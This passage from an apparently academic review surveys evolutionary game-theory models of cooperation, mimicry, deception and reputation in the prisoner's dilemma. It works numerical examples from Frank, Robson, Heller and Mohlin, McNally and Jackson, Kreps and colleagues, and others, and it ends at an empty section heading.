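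This works only if every mutation that changes a person's conduct does so by changing the emotion, which Koliofotis assumes. A mutation might instead act after the emotion in the causal chain, so that someone feels and shows as much sympathy as anybody but acts on it less. The sign would then stay the same. Koliofotis considers a related possibility, that separate mechanisms produce the sign and the conduct. He answers that evolution usually modifies existing structures, so the two mechanisms would probably share parts, and a change to one would often affect the other. That makes false beards harder to produce, but not impossible. He also leaves open which human emotions go with distinct expressions and particular social behaviour.

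### The secret handshake

Even a perfect sign doesn't explain how cooperation begins in a population where everyone defects. Robson (1990) suggested a way in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. He considered a population at one stable outcome of a game when another stable outcome would be better for everyone. A few newcomers send a signal that no one else sends and that doesn't lower their payoffs. They treat everyone else as the population already does, so they lose nothing, and they play the better outcome with each other.

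In the prisoner's dilemma, conditional cooperators who enter a population of defectors recognise one another by a signal, so they do better than the defectors from the start. Any new signal will work, even one unconnected with emotion or character.

Heller and Mohlin list two obstacles that other economists found. The newcomers cannot recognise each other if the population already uses every available signal, and the population might respond to the newcomers in a way that leaves them worse off than everybody else. The second obstacle doesn't arise among simple defectors, since a newcomer who defects against them gets a payoff of 1, the same as they do.

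The larger problem is later mimicry. In Robson's games, copying the signal in order to cheat brings no gain, because the better outcome is stable once players reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, mimics do gain by defecting, so they spread until everyone gives the signal and defects, which makes the signal useless.

Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, study a version in which the signal may cost something. A cost lets cooperation return after everyone has come to signal and defect. Plain defectors then do better because they avoid the cost, so the signal falls out of use and a new group of handshakers can use it to cooperate. Wiseman and Yilankaya show that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become extremely rare. The handshake can therefore produce spells of cooperation, but not a lasting cooperative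 population. In some of the paper's simulations, a higher payoff for defecting on a cooperator raised the level of cooperation.

### When preferences evolve

People may recognise a person's preferences, rather than her rule of conduct, and work out from them what she will do. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered this approach in 1992, and it is now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In these models, people act on their own preferences, but only material payoffs determine which preferences spread.

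Suppose a person would feel guilty about cheating someone who cooperates, and the guilt would outweigh a gain of 2 points. She would rather get 3 by cooperating than 5 by cheating, so she cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate. She feels no guilt about defecting against a defector. If others can see her preferences, she gets 3 with people like herself and 1 with selfish people, so guilt can spread even though it never raises her material payoff at the moment she acts on it.

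If two guilt-prone people each expect the other to defect, both will defect and neither will regret it. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium between them, as is mutual cooperation. This circularity, in which each waits for the other, troubled Gauthier's critics. A modeller has to resolve it by assuming which equilibrium the pair will play.

Visible preferences don't always make people kinder. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, use a game in which each player chooses how much effort to put in. If player *i* chooses *a*ᵢ and the partner chooses *a*ⱼ, player *i* receives

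*a*ᵢ(*κa*ⱼ + *m* − *a*ᵢ),

where *m* is a positive constant. When *κ* is positive, each player's effort helps the other, and when it is negative it harms the other. Players care about their own payoff plus *α* times their partner's, so a positive *α* is altruism and a negative *α* is spite. Earlier work by Alex Possajennikov had shown that, when everyone can see everyone else's *α*, the only evolutionarily stable value is

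*α* = *κ*/(2 − *κ*).

With *κ* = 0.5, people come to give their partner's payoff a third of the weight they give their own. If *m* is 1, each then gets 0.469, compared with 0.444 if both were selfish and 0.5 if both cared equally about each other. The altruist puts in more effort, and a partner who knows this finds it worthwhile to do the same. With *κ* = −0.5, the stable weight *α* is −0.2. A spiteful player also puts in more effort, but a partner who knows this puts in less. When both are spiteful, each gets 0.156, compared with 0.160 if both were selfish.

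### Preferences seen always, often or never

When people can't see each other's preferences, guilt or altruism doesn't earn a person better treatment and can only keep them from taking the best material payoff available. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, examined this in 2001. DiGiovanni and colleagues summarise the results as showing that preferences that lead people away from the equilibrium of the material game can evolve only if players have some information about each other's preferences. Without that information, everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

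The opposite happens when players see each other's preferences always, or often enough. Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that the only stable outcomes are then efficient ones, those with the highest total material payoff. With the common payoffs, the efficient outcome is mutual cooperation, which gives the pair 6. The reason is again the secret handshake, with preferences in place of the signal. Newcomers to any inefficient population can treat existing members as those members treat each other, while recognising their own kind and doing better among themselves. That rules out the mildly altruistic population in the effort game, because players who cared about each other's payoffs as much as their own would get more. Possajennikov's result holds only because he considered a narrower set of preferences.

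The theorem shows which outcomes cannot last, but mutual cooperation still has to resist selfish newcomers. Suppose that everyone is guilt-prone and cooperates unless they see that their partner is selfish. A selfish newcomer then does worse than the others only if they recognise him as selfish more than half the time, as with the mimic among conditional cooperators.

Guilt-prone newcomers can get started among defectors with much less visibility. Suppose each has a 10% chance of recognising another, independently of whether the other recognises her, and cooperates only when she does. When two of them meet they average 1.29, counting the times when only one of them cooperates, and they still get 1 against defectors. If they remained this cautious after taking over, a selfish newcomer would get only 1, but they would average 1.29 instead of 3. To get close to 3, they have to cooperate with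 partners whose disposition they can't identify, and then they need the 50% chance of spotting a selfish partner.

*Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that visibility also matters for cooperators who ask what would be best if everyone acted as they do. Whether they displace ordinary payoff-maximisers depends on whether players can signal their type.

All this assumes that people meet at random. Heller and Mohlin cite work showing that non-selfish preferences can evolve even when nobody can see them, if similar people meet more often than they would by chance. Suppose a person meets her own type with probability *s* and otherwise meets someone at random. Unconditional cooperators can then enter a population of defectors if *s* is more than a third, and keep defectors out if it is more than half. Frank's cooperators met each other more often because they chose their partners,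 but living near relatives or joining the same club could have the same effect without anyone judging character.

### What complexity costs change

In the indirect approach, people always choose the best response to what they can see of their partner's preferences. This excludes people who make the same move whoever their partner is. DiGiovanni and colleagues add such people and assume that their partners know what that move is.

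In the effort game with *κ* = 0.5 and *m* = 1, the stable altruists each choose an effort of 0.75. A newcomer who always chooses 0.75 earns the same payoff as they do, because 0.75 is also their best reply to her. Selection therefore does not remove her, and altruism is no longer the only possible result. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of symmetric games, a population that always plays the material equilibrium is also stable in the weak sense that newcomers earn no more. They also prove that no strategy in these games is stable in the stronger sense that rare newcomers who do equally well must die out.

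The model then penalises complex strategies, because working out the best reply to each partner takes more thought than always making the same move. In a single game, any penalty, however small, leaves only one stable strategy, which is to play the material equilibrium every time.

By the same reasoning, a lone mutant or very small group using the secret handshake dies out. Suppose that recognising one's own kind and treating them differently lowers a player's payoff by 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Handshakers who make up a share *c* of a population of defectors then average 0.9 + 2*c*, which exceeds the defectors' payoff of 1 only when *c* is over 5%. A group of newcomers who arrived together might exceed 5%.

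Across several games, the penalty can instead favour people who care about others, because they can apply the same concern in every game, while people with fixed habits need a separate habit for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten playing two versions of the effort game, with a penalty for each distinct habit. When the penalty was large enough, the population usually ended up with altruistic or spiteful preferences, depending on whether effort mostly helped or harmed the other player. When the two games were almost alike, or one of them hardly ever came up, a single fixed move won instead.

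The penalty for each extra habit had to be far larger than the penalty for thinking (0.001 against 0.00001 in one set of runs). The researchers concede that this may look unrealistic, but suggest that the penalty for being able to reason is mostly incurred once, whereas a person has to learn each new habit and remember when to use it. More important for cooperation, preferences that survive in this way need not benefit anyone. When effort harmed the other player in 90% of games, the population converged on preferences that gave it nearly the lowest total payoff.

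### The objection that mimicry is assumed away

Frank's cooperators, the handshakers and the guilt-prone all prosper because a particular kind of person gives off a particular sign. All three are therefore open to Larry Samuelson and Robson's objection that a theory of cooperation cannot just assume mimicry is impossible. Samuelson and Robson concluded that the indirect approach will remain incomplete until the same model explains how preferences, signals and reactions to signals all evolve.

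The objection applies slightly differently to each model. Frank's model leaves out defectors who look honest. The indirect models allow every preference, including entirely selfish ones, but no one in them can have selfish preferences and appear to have others. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya lower the chance that people see each other's preferences, but when someone's preferences aren't seen, others simply don't know what they are. A mimic is worse because others think they know her preferences and are wrong.

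DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that assuming preferences are visible is a substantive assumption, because players often have reason to send deceptive signals. They defend it by citing theorems showing that, under certain conditions, players who keep meeting and update their beliefs correctly will come to predict each other accurately. But in repeated play people can also cooperate because they fear retaliation, so the defence is weakest in one-off exchanges like the stamp swap, where visible dispositions matter most.

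Frank did allow one side of the contest, scrutiny, to evolve. According to *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, he argued that people will evolve to invest more in scrutiny the more they lose by meeting cheats. By the same logic, cheats should evolve to invest more in manipulation the more they gain by succeeding. Under the common payoffs, a conditional cooperator loses 1 by being fooled, while the mimic who fools her gains 4. So when people can't choose their partners, a mimic has four times as much to gain from a better disguise as a cooperator has from seeing through it.

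## Evolutionary models in which the ability to deceive also evolves

A mimic may gain more from a better disguise than a cooperator gains from seeing through it, but a better disguise also takes resources. Heller and Mohlin assume that the ability to deceive reduces fitness, and let it evolve together with people's preferences. They find that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is stable only if this loss of fitness is large enough compared with the gain from cheating the people deceived.

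### How deception works in the model

Each person inherits or copies a set of preferences, as in the indirect evolutionary approach, and also a level of cognitive sophistication, which is a whole number *n*. Level *n* reduces her fitness by *k*(*n*), which is zero at level 1 and rises with *n*. Heller and Mohlin suggest two reasons why higher levels reduce fitness. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and someone who spends time learning to manipulate people has less time to learn other skills.

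People meet at random and play once. If one player is more sophisticated than the other, she deceives him with a probability *q* that depends on both their levels. When she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. He then does what he thinks best given that belief. A conditional cooperator who believes she will cooperate will cooperate too, so she can defect and get a payoff of 5.

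If the deception fails, or if both players have the same level and so cannot deceive each other, each player sees the other's preferences correctly. They then play an equilibrium, in which neither would prefer a different move given what the other does.

A deceiver knows before she moves whether she has fooled her partner, so she can defect if she has and cooperate if she hasn't. This makes her more dangerous than the mimics in the earlier examples, who always defected and got only 1 when they failed. When she fails, she can still get 3 by cooperating, minus the payoff she gives up for her ability.

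### When cooperation survives

Suppose that everyone else is a level-1 cooperator. A deceiver at level *n* averages

3 + *g* × *q*(*n*, 1) − *k*(*n*),

where *g* is the deviation gain, 2 in the common payoffs. She does better than the cooperators if *g* is greater than *k*(*n*)/*q*(*n*, 1), the cost of her ability divided by its chance of success. The effective cost of deception, *c*, is the lowest value of this ratio at any level above 1:

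*c* = min over *n* ≥ 2 of *k*(*n*)/*q*(*n*, 1).

Heller and Mohlin prove three results about games in which no two outcomes tie and each player has a move that holds the other below the cooperative payoff, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma:

- In any stable population, everyone plays the efficient outcome in every match. With the common payoffs, that outcome is mutual cooperation.
- Everyone in a stable population has the lowest level of sophistication.
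- A stable population exists if and only if the efficient outcome has both players making the same move and *g* is at most *c*.

Suppose that only one deceptive ability is available and that it costs 0.8. Whether cooperation survives depends on how often the ability works and how much a deceiver gets for exploiting a cooperator:

| Payoff for exploiting a cooperator | Chance of success | *g* | *c* | Deceiver's average payoff | Is cooperation stable? |
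|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 | No |
| 5 | 30% | 2 | 2.67 | 2.8 | Yes |
| 5.8 | 30% | 2.8 | 2.67 | 3.04 | No |

Because *c* is a minimum over all levels, cooperators can be safe from unskilled deceivers but vulnerable to skilled ones. Suppose that, with the original payoff of 5, people can also reach a higher level that costs 1.4 and succeeds 80% of the time. The effective cost falls from 2.67 to 1.75, and the more skilled deceivers invade with an average payoff of 3.2.

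In the models of Frank and Fearon, the share of cheats does not depend on how much they gain by cheating. Here that gain helps determine whether cooperation is stable. The victim's loss doesn't appear in the stability condition because it doesn't affect how well a rare deceiver does.

### Why deceivers do not form a stable population

When *g* exceeds *c*, deceivers can invade a population of cooperators, but they can't replace it with a stable population of deceivers. If everyone is a deceiver and they defect against each other, newcomers with the same level of sophistication can use the secret handshake to get 3 from each other instead of 1, with the same cost subtracted from both payoffs. This works even if deception has almost no cost and never fails against less sophisticated people, because people with equal sophistication still see each other's preferences.

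If the deceivers cooperate with each other instead, they all have an ability that doesn't work on anyone they meet and that lowers each one's payoff by 0.8, from 3 to 2.2. They can cooperate in full view of each other only if they don't strictly prefer cheating a cooperator to cooperating with one. They might therefore also cooperate with simple newcomers, who would then get 3.

They might also cheat those newcomers. If they did so half the time, a newcomer would average only 1.5 and couldn't get established. But Heller and Mohlin call a population stable only if it withstands newcomers in every equilibrium that might follow their arrival. The population of deceivers fails this test, although it may not break down quickly.

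A mixture of simple cooperators and deceivers cannot be stable either. When a deceiver cheats a cooperator, the pair gets 5 in total, whereas two people of the same type cooperate and get 6. Each type therefore does better relative to the other as it becomes more common, because it meets its own kind more often.

Suppose deception costs 1.2 and succeeds half the time. The effective cost is then 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, so cooperation is stable against a few deceivers. When deceivers make up 40% of the population, cooperators and deceivers both have an average payoff of 2.4. Deceivers die out below that share and take over above it. Cooperation can therefore be stable in Heller and Mohlin's sense and still collapse if enough deceivers enter at once.

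Heller and Mohlin conjecture that a population with no stable state will cycle endlessly between a stage in which almost everyone is simple and cooperative and one in which people of different levels coexist and often fail to cooperate. They compare this with the cycles in Wiseman and Yilankaya's secret handshake model, but leave the analysis to future work.

### What happens to exposed deceivers

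The condition that *g* must be at most *c* depends on the possibility that people will cooperate with a deceiver they have detected. In the basic model, they care about what she will do this time, not what kind of person she is, so they may cooperate if she is willing to do so once her deception has failed.

Heller and Mohlin also consider preferences that depend on the partner's type. People may then want to cooperate with their own type and defect against everyone else. A whole population can now remain sophisticated, because the others will defect against a simple cooperator who tries to avoid the cost of sophistication. Suppose that level 2 costs 0.8, level 3 costs 2, and a level-3 player deceives a level-2 player half the time. Moving from level 2 to level 3 costs another 1.2, so the effective cost of deceiving level 2 is 1.2 ÷ 0.5, or 2.4. If no higher level has a lower effective cost,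 people can all stay at level 2, cooperate and get 2.2 after subtracting the 0.8 cost of an ability that they use only as protection.

Heller and Mohlin state that *g* must still be no greater than this effective cost. But in their proof, people who aren't deceived cooperate with the newcomer, and people with these preferences would refuse. The deceiver in the earlier example has a cost of 0.8 and succeeds half the time. If cooperators defect whenever they detect her deception, she gets 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2.2 after the cost. She can't invade a population of level-1 cooperators, who get 3, even though *g* is 2 and *c* is only 1.6. Refusing to cooperate with exposed deceivers can therefore protect cooperation where the basic condition implies that it would fail.

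### One skill or two

Heller and Mohlin use a single trait for deceiving others and for avoiding deception. These are different tasks. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* uses "manipulation" for persuading a partner that one will cooperate and "mindreading" for working out what the partner will do. Heller and Mohlin accept that the two abilities probably differ, but argue that both draw on general intelligence and on the capacity to think about other people's thoughts. Their results also change little if less sophisticated people have a small chance of deceiving more sophisticated ones.

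The simplification matters more for the defence of cooperation. In their model, nobody can become harder to fool without also becoming better at fooling others. This excludes cautious, honest people who learn only to spot lies, although they are the most likely to protect a cooperative population.

### Victims who never learn

A deceiver in this model can convince her partner that she will do something nobody in the population ever does. The partner doesn't become more sceptical after many false promises, however common deceivers are. Heller and Mohlin defend this assumption by supposing that each deceiver tells a different story, so a victim never hears enough similar stories to learn how often they are false. This is plausible for an elaborate fraud, but less so for a simple promise to post a stamp.

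Deceivers should do worse when deception is weaker, so Heller and Mohlin expect cooperation to remain stable wherever it is stable in their model. For future work, they suggest a different model in which sophisticated people copy the signals of simpler ones and everyone correctly infers how reliable those signals are.

### When a failed deception does not reveal everything

The stability of cooperation in this model depends on the assumption that people always see each other's preferences when nobody is deceived. In an extension, Heller and Mohlin suppose instead that each player then sees the partner's type with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. For any *p* below 1, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not stable, even if deception is never worthwhile. If *p* is also above 0, no other outcome is stable either.

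Hume's knave, who cheats only occasionally, helps to explain why. Cooperators who can always tell whom they are dealing with can refuse anyone who might cheat even occasionally. But if they sometimes can't tell, they must accept a small risk of being cheated, because otherwise a few cheats would stop them from cooperating with any partner they couldn't identify, even though most of these partners are honest.

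Suppose cooperators cooperate with anyone who is at least 90% likely to cooperate. A knave who cheats one time in ten meets this threshold and does better than the cooperators, even if her partners know exactly how often she cheats. The vigilance that kept out entirely selfish newcomers in the models with fixed visibility doesn't keep her out.

This problem doesn't arise when the efficient outcome is already an equilibrium of the material game, since nobody gains by departing from it. For the prisoner's dilemma, Heller and Mohlin suggest using a weaker definition of stability or following the population over time. Their result shows that some newcomer can always do better than the cooperators, but not how much cooperation would be lost.

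### Games in which deceivers and their victims coexist

With the common payoffs, a deceiver who cheats a cooperator gains 2 and the cooperator loses 3. Heller and Mohlin's two examples of lasting coexistence, however, come from games in which the deceiver gains at least as much as the victim loses.

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. Suppose that level-2 players always deceive level-1 players but have 1 deducted from their payoff, and that the deductions for higher levels are too large to be worthwhile. If half the population is at each level, a level-1 player loses to everyone at level 2 and averages −0.5. A level-2 player beats everyone at level 1 and averages 0.5 before the deduction, so she also ends up with −0.5. Everyone would be better off if nobody had learned to deceive. The two levels do equally well whatever their shares, and if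 nearly everyone is at level 2, the average approaches −1, the worst payoff in the game. This mixture of levels depends on their payoffs being exactly equal, and a slight change to the payoffs can remove it.

The other example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two peaceful players get 1 each and two aggressive players get 0. An aggressive player who meets a peaceful one gains an extra *g*, and the peaceful one loses *l*. Heller and Mohlin again assume that people want to cooperate only with their own type, and that a more sophisticated player always deceives a less sophisticated one.

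When *g* = 0.6, *l* = 0.3, level 2 costs 0.45 and level 3 costs 1, the population settles with half its members at level 1 and half at level 2. Players cooperate with others at their own level, but those at level 2 exploit those at level 1. Both groups have an average payoff of 0.85. If level 2 becomes more common, its players have fewer victims and do worse than those at level 1, so the population returns to an even split. If *l* were larger than *g*, as it is in the commonly used payoffs, no such mixture would be stable.

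### Deception that becomes easier to spot

Deceivers can also persist in the prisoner's dilemma if their success makes other players more alert. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) study a repeated prisoner's dilemma with conditional cooperators, deceivers who give up some of their payoff to hide their defection, and defectors who don't hide it. They first assume that a deceiver's chance of success doesn't depend on how common deceivers are.

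Suppose, using the common payoffs, that a disguise works 90% of the time and lowers a deceiver's payoff by 0.8, and that deceivers always defect. A deceiver among cooperators averages 3.8, so deceivers spread. Once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to fool and get only 0.2 each. Undisguised defectors get 1, so they replace the deceivers in turn. In McNally and Jackson's model, a few conditional cooperators cannot then bring cooperation back, because they sometimes cooperate with undisguised defectors by mistake and so do worse than the defectors around them.

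McNally and Jackson then let deception become less effective as it becomes more common. They use the simplest rule, in which a deceiver's chance of success equals the share of the population who are not deceivers. With the common payoffs and a deception cost of 0.8, the population settles at about 71% cooperators and 29% deceivers, and both types earn an average payoff of about 2.2. If deceivers become more common, cooperators detect a larger fraction of them, and the deceivers' share falls again. Under this rule the first deceiver almost always succeeds, so cooperators can't keep deceivers out unless the cost of deception is very high.

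Cooperators in this model become more vigilant without any disadvantage to themselves. McNally and Jackson suggest that cooperators could learn vigilance from experience, but they don't let it evolve as a separate trait.

McNally and Jackson also tested the prediction that more cooperation creates more opportunities for deception. They compared reports of deception in 24 primate species with how many of three cooperative behaviours each species shows: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. More cooperative species had more reported deception, even after they controlled for brain size and how much researchers had studied each species (*p* = 0.005 in the full data). But the reports are mostly anecdotes, and a correlation can't show that cooperation led to the deception. They call the comparison initial support, not an authoritative test.

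### Arms races between deceivers and detectors

People who encounter deception can learn to detect it, or they can stop relying on the signal. *A sheep in wolf's clothing* (2019) examines this choice in predators and prey. Whether and how long an arms race between deception and detection continues depends on how much deceivers gain and how much others lose by ignoring signals. If the stamp collectors ignored signals, they would have to give up trade with strangers. If they can easily trade with people they know, they have little reason to keep getting better at spotting cheats.

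*Shibboleth* (Goodman, Caines and Foley, 2023) simulates a contest between mimics and listeners. The title comes from a biblical story in which soldiers identified their enemies by asking them to pronounce "shibboleth". The mimics are outsiders who imitate a group's pronunciation on a ten-step scale from "s" to "sh". Each mimic can shift her pronunciation by a certain number of steps, and each listener accepts sounds within a certain distance of his own. A listener who accepts a mimic incurs a penalty, as does a mimic who fails.

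Goodman and colleagues found that mimicry and detection ability were better predictors of which pronunciations took over than the cost of being caught. They conclude that the chance of detection may matter more than the penalty. However, they used a single number to set the limits on both abilities, and raising it made mimics more skilled and listeners more tolerant. Varying this number therefore changes the overall advantage of mimics, but can't show what happens when mimics and listeners both improve, as they would in an arms race.

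In Hartvigsen's (2026) *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, players on a grid copy what each neighbour claims to have done last, and their tendency to tell the truth about their own last move evolves. The model does not include detection, and the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Populations that begin with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors end up as truthful cooperators if players initially tell the truth at least 75% of the time, and as lying defectors if they initially do so less than about 70% of the time.

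The liars average 2.5 per game, not much less than the honest cooperators' 3. They do so well because players continue to believe their neighbours even when everyone lies, so liars trick each other into cooperating. A player who ignored her neighbours' claims and always defected would do better than the liars around her, but Hartvigsen doesn't let players evolve to ignore claims.

Skill at manipulation does not always work against cooperation. *"Machiavellian" Intelligence as a Basis for the Evolution of Cooperative Dispositions* (Orbell, Morikawa and colleagues, 2004) reports simulations in which selection for such skills allowed cooperative dispositions to spread even in conditions unfavourable to cooperation. The simulated agents evolved a combination of well-developed Machiavellian intelligence, modest mistrust and a strong disposition to cooperate.

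### Reading and being readable as separate traits

Rtischev (2016), in *Evolution of Mindsight and Psychological Commitment among Strategically Interacting Agents*, separates the ability to read others from the willingness to be read. One player moves first and can give up some payoff to gain "mindsight", the ability to see how a transparent partner makes decisions. The other moves second and can give up some payoff to be transparent. Rtischev finds only one stable population in which all players in the same role are alike. In that population, no first mover has mindsight, no second mover is transparent, and everyone maximises their own payoff.

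The car sale shows why universal honesty doesn't last. If every seller is transparent and trustworthy, a buyer who pays without checking saves the resources that mindsight requires. Once enough buyers do this, a seller can stop being transparent and keep both the money and the car.

Trustworthy sellers need not disappear, though. Suppose mindsight and transparency each cost 0.1. Some buyers check and pay only transparent, trustworthy sellers, while the rest pay everyone. The two kinds of buyer do equally well when 90% of sellers are trustworthy, and trustworthy and dishonest sellers do equally well when 52.5% of buyers check. Checking and cheating rise and fall in response to each other, as in Fearon's model, but here the population circles around these proportions without settling.

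Rtischev's dishonest sellers can hide how they make decisions, but they can't fake trustworthiness. A buyer with mindsight always knows when a seller is hiding his decision-making and never misreads one who isn't. The population circles around a point where a dishonest seller's average payoff is 2.9. If he could convince every buyer that he was transparent and trustworthy, he would get 5, so learning to deceive them would be worthwhile if it reduced his payoff by less than 2.1.

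## Models of reputation and of the gain from a false one

Rtischev's buyers could pay to see how a seller makes decisions. Most people can judge a stranger only by past conduct, and a defector who knows this has a reason to behave well for a while.

How much good conduct reveals about a person depends on how often defectors imitate cooperators. Suppose that 10% of people are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors. If defectors never imitate cooperators, a single cooperative act proves that someone is a cooperator. If defectors imitate them half the time, the probability that someone is a cooperator is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18%, after one cooperative act and 78% after five. If defectors always imitate cooperators, the probability stays at 10% however long the record is.

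### Imitation in a game with a known end

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows when a selfish player will imitate a cooperator. Two players play a fixed number of rounds and remember all the earlier ones. If both know that both are selfish, they never cooperate. They defect in the last round because there is no later round in which the other could respond. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate for some time.

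Kreps and colleagues change one assumption. The second player thinks there is a small chance *t* that the first plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move. Otherwise he is selfish. If he ever makes a move that a tit-for-tat player wouldn't make, she knows he is selfish, and both defect from then on.

Suppose she has just cooperated and *n* rounds remain. If he defects, he gets at most 5 now, which is 4 more than under mutual defection, and nothing extra later. If he cooperates, he may get 0 now, which is 1 less than under mutual defection. But she still thinks he may be genuine, and she has good reason to find out. A genuine partner would give her 3 in every remaining round, while a false one costs her only 1 before she stops cooperating. In the common payoffs, Kreps and colleagues' proof implies that he can then expect at least 2*t*(*n* − 2) − 7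 more than mutual defection would give him in the later rounds. Imitation is therefore certainly better when 2*t*(*n* − 2) − 8 is more than 4, or

*n* > 2 + 6/*t*.

If *t* is 10%, he imitates a cooperator whenever more than 62 rounds remain, and if it is 1%, whenever more than 602 remain. These numbers don't depend on the length of the game. In a game of 10,000 rounds, a 1% chance makes him play tit-for-tat for the first 9,398. Kreps and colleagues call the bound loose and give an example in which defection should appear only in the last round.

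A false partner will stop imitating a genuine one by the next-to-last round, because she will defect in the last round whatever he does. If she cooperates in the next-to-last round, she gets 8 over the two rounds from a genuine partner and 1 from a false one. If she defects, she gets 6 from a genuine partner and 2 from a false one. She should therefore cooperate only if she thinks he is at least one-third likely to be genuine. If she started at 1%, she can reach one-third only if selfish players sometimes defect earlier, which makes a partner who hasn't defected more likely to be genuine.

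The imitator can gain without fooling his partner. Suppose she knows he is selfish, but he isn't sure that she knows. He plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she does better that way too. Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation until near the end of the game remains rational as long as his selfishness isn't common knowledge.

The result depends on what the rare genuine partner is like. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who may enjoy mutual cooperation more than cheating, like the guilt-prone people in the indirect evolutionary models. If only one of the two players might be like this, both defect throughout. The selfish player is sure to defect in the last round, and even someone who enjoys mutual cooperation doesn't want to cooperate with a defector, so the reasoning from the last round back to the first still holds. If each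 player might be like this, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also fail to cooperate at all. A tit-for-tat player avoids this problem because he cooperates in the first round whatever he expects the other player to do.

Kreps and colleagues take the small chance of a genuine partner as given. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* explains that chance with an evolutionary model that contains both rational players and tit-for-tat players. In the simulations in Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, partial cooperation can flourish for long periods, but other strategies eventually exploit cooperation and drive it out.

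### When a betrayal pays

In most settings where reputation matters, nobody knows which round will be the last, and many betrayals go unnoticed. Suppose a player values a point in the next round at *δ* points now, either because he is impatient or because the next round may never come. The stakes are *m* times the usual in the present round and return to normal afterwards. If he betrays a cooperative partner, there is a chance *d* that others find out and stop cooperating with him.

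The betrayal earns him 5*m* instead of 3*m*, a gain of 2*m*. If others find out, he gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Those losses add up to 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + …, or 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), and he incurs them with probability *d*. One betrayal therefore pays when 2*m* is more than 2*dδ*/(1 − *δ*), or

*m* > *dδ*/(1 − *δ*).

The table gives the stakes above which he should betray his partner, as a multiple of the usual stakes:

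| Weight on the next round (*δ*) | Others always find out | They find out one time in five | They find out one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 19.8 | 9.9 |

At *δ* = 0.9, a player who is certain of exposure stays honest unless the stakes are more than nine times the usual. If others discover only one betrayal in ten, he should cheat even at ordinary stakes and continue until he is caught. He has only a 12% chance of getting through twenty betrayals undetected. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012) describes a similar result for players who observe each other's conduct imperfectly. A selfish player can hide an occasional betrayal behind errors of observation, but in the long run his betrayals almost surely reveal that he is selfish.

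When large stakes come up from time to time, a deceiver also has to consider whether to wait for a better opportunity. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies this problem for double agents. An intelligence service that uses a double agent to mislead the enemy risks exposing him, so it may want to save him for a more important occasion. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies the same reasoning to secret ways into an opponent's computers. It finds that waiting is worthwhile when using such a resource is likely to expose it, when the resource is likely to survive if left unused, and when rare events have very large stakes.

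A good reputation can be worth more to a patient deceiver than to an honest person, so he may be more reliable in small matters because he plans to cheat in a large one. Suppose that *δ* is 0.9, that others find out about one betrayal in five, and that in one round out of ten the stakes are ten times the usual. In present value, someone who always cooperates can expect 38 points more than he would get from constant mutual defection, while someone who cheats only in the big rounds can expect 49 more. Because the cheat has more to lose from exposure, he won't betray anyone for less than 4.4 times the usual stakes. If he expected to stay honest afterwards, 3.4 times would be enough.

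A record of honesty in small deals is weak evidence of honesty in large ones. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes a simulated market in which some sellers were honest in small sales and cheated in large ones. Under four of the five reputation systems tested, these sellers earned 126% to 225% of honest sellers' profits. They earned only 35% under the fifth, which adjusted a seller's standing in proportion to the value of each sale.

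Another defence is to avoid large stakes. Axelrod suggests writing treaties in stages that matter about equally, as in a staged withdrawal of troops, so that neither side has an especially good moment to break the agreement. The stamp collectors could do the same by exchanging a valuable collection a few stamps at a time.

### What a false reputation is worth

The value of a good name also depends on how many people are willing to cooperate with someone who has one. Suppose that some share of the population does so and the rest defect against everyone. Defecting against the rest doesn't harm a player's name. With ordinary stakes and *δ* = 0.9, a good name is worth this many points more than constant mutual defection:

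| Share who cooperate | If he is honest | If he always cheats and others find out 5% of the time | If he always cheats and others find out 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 25.6 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 16.3 | 7.1 |

Concealment and a good reputation each make the other more valuable. A cheat who lowers his chance of exposure from 40% to 5% gains 17.1 points where 90% of people cooperate and 9.2 where half do. If he had no good reputation, nobody would cooperate with him, and concealment would gain him nothing. Likewise, a good reputation is worth more than 18 points only to someone who can hide his cheating.

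A false reputation is therefore worth most where many people are honest and few check. These conditions tend to occur together, since in Fearon's model people stop checking when mimics are rare. Reputation also makes it worthwhile to invest more in deception, because a deceiver with a good name can use the same ability repeatedly, whereas the effective cost of deception is calculated for a single meeting.

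### Strangers who see part of a record

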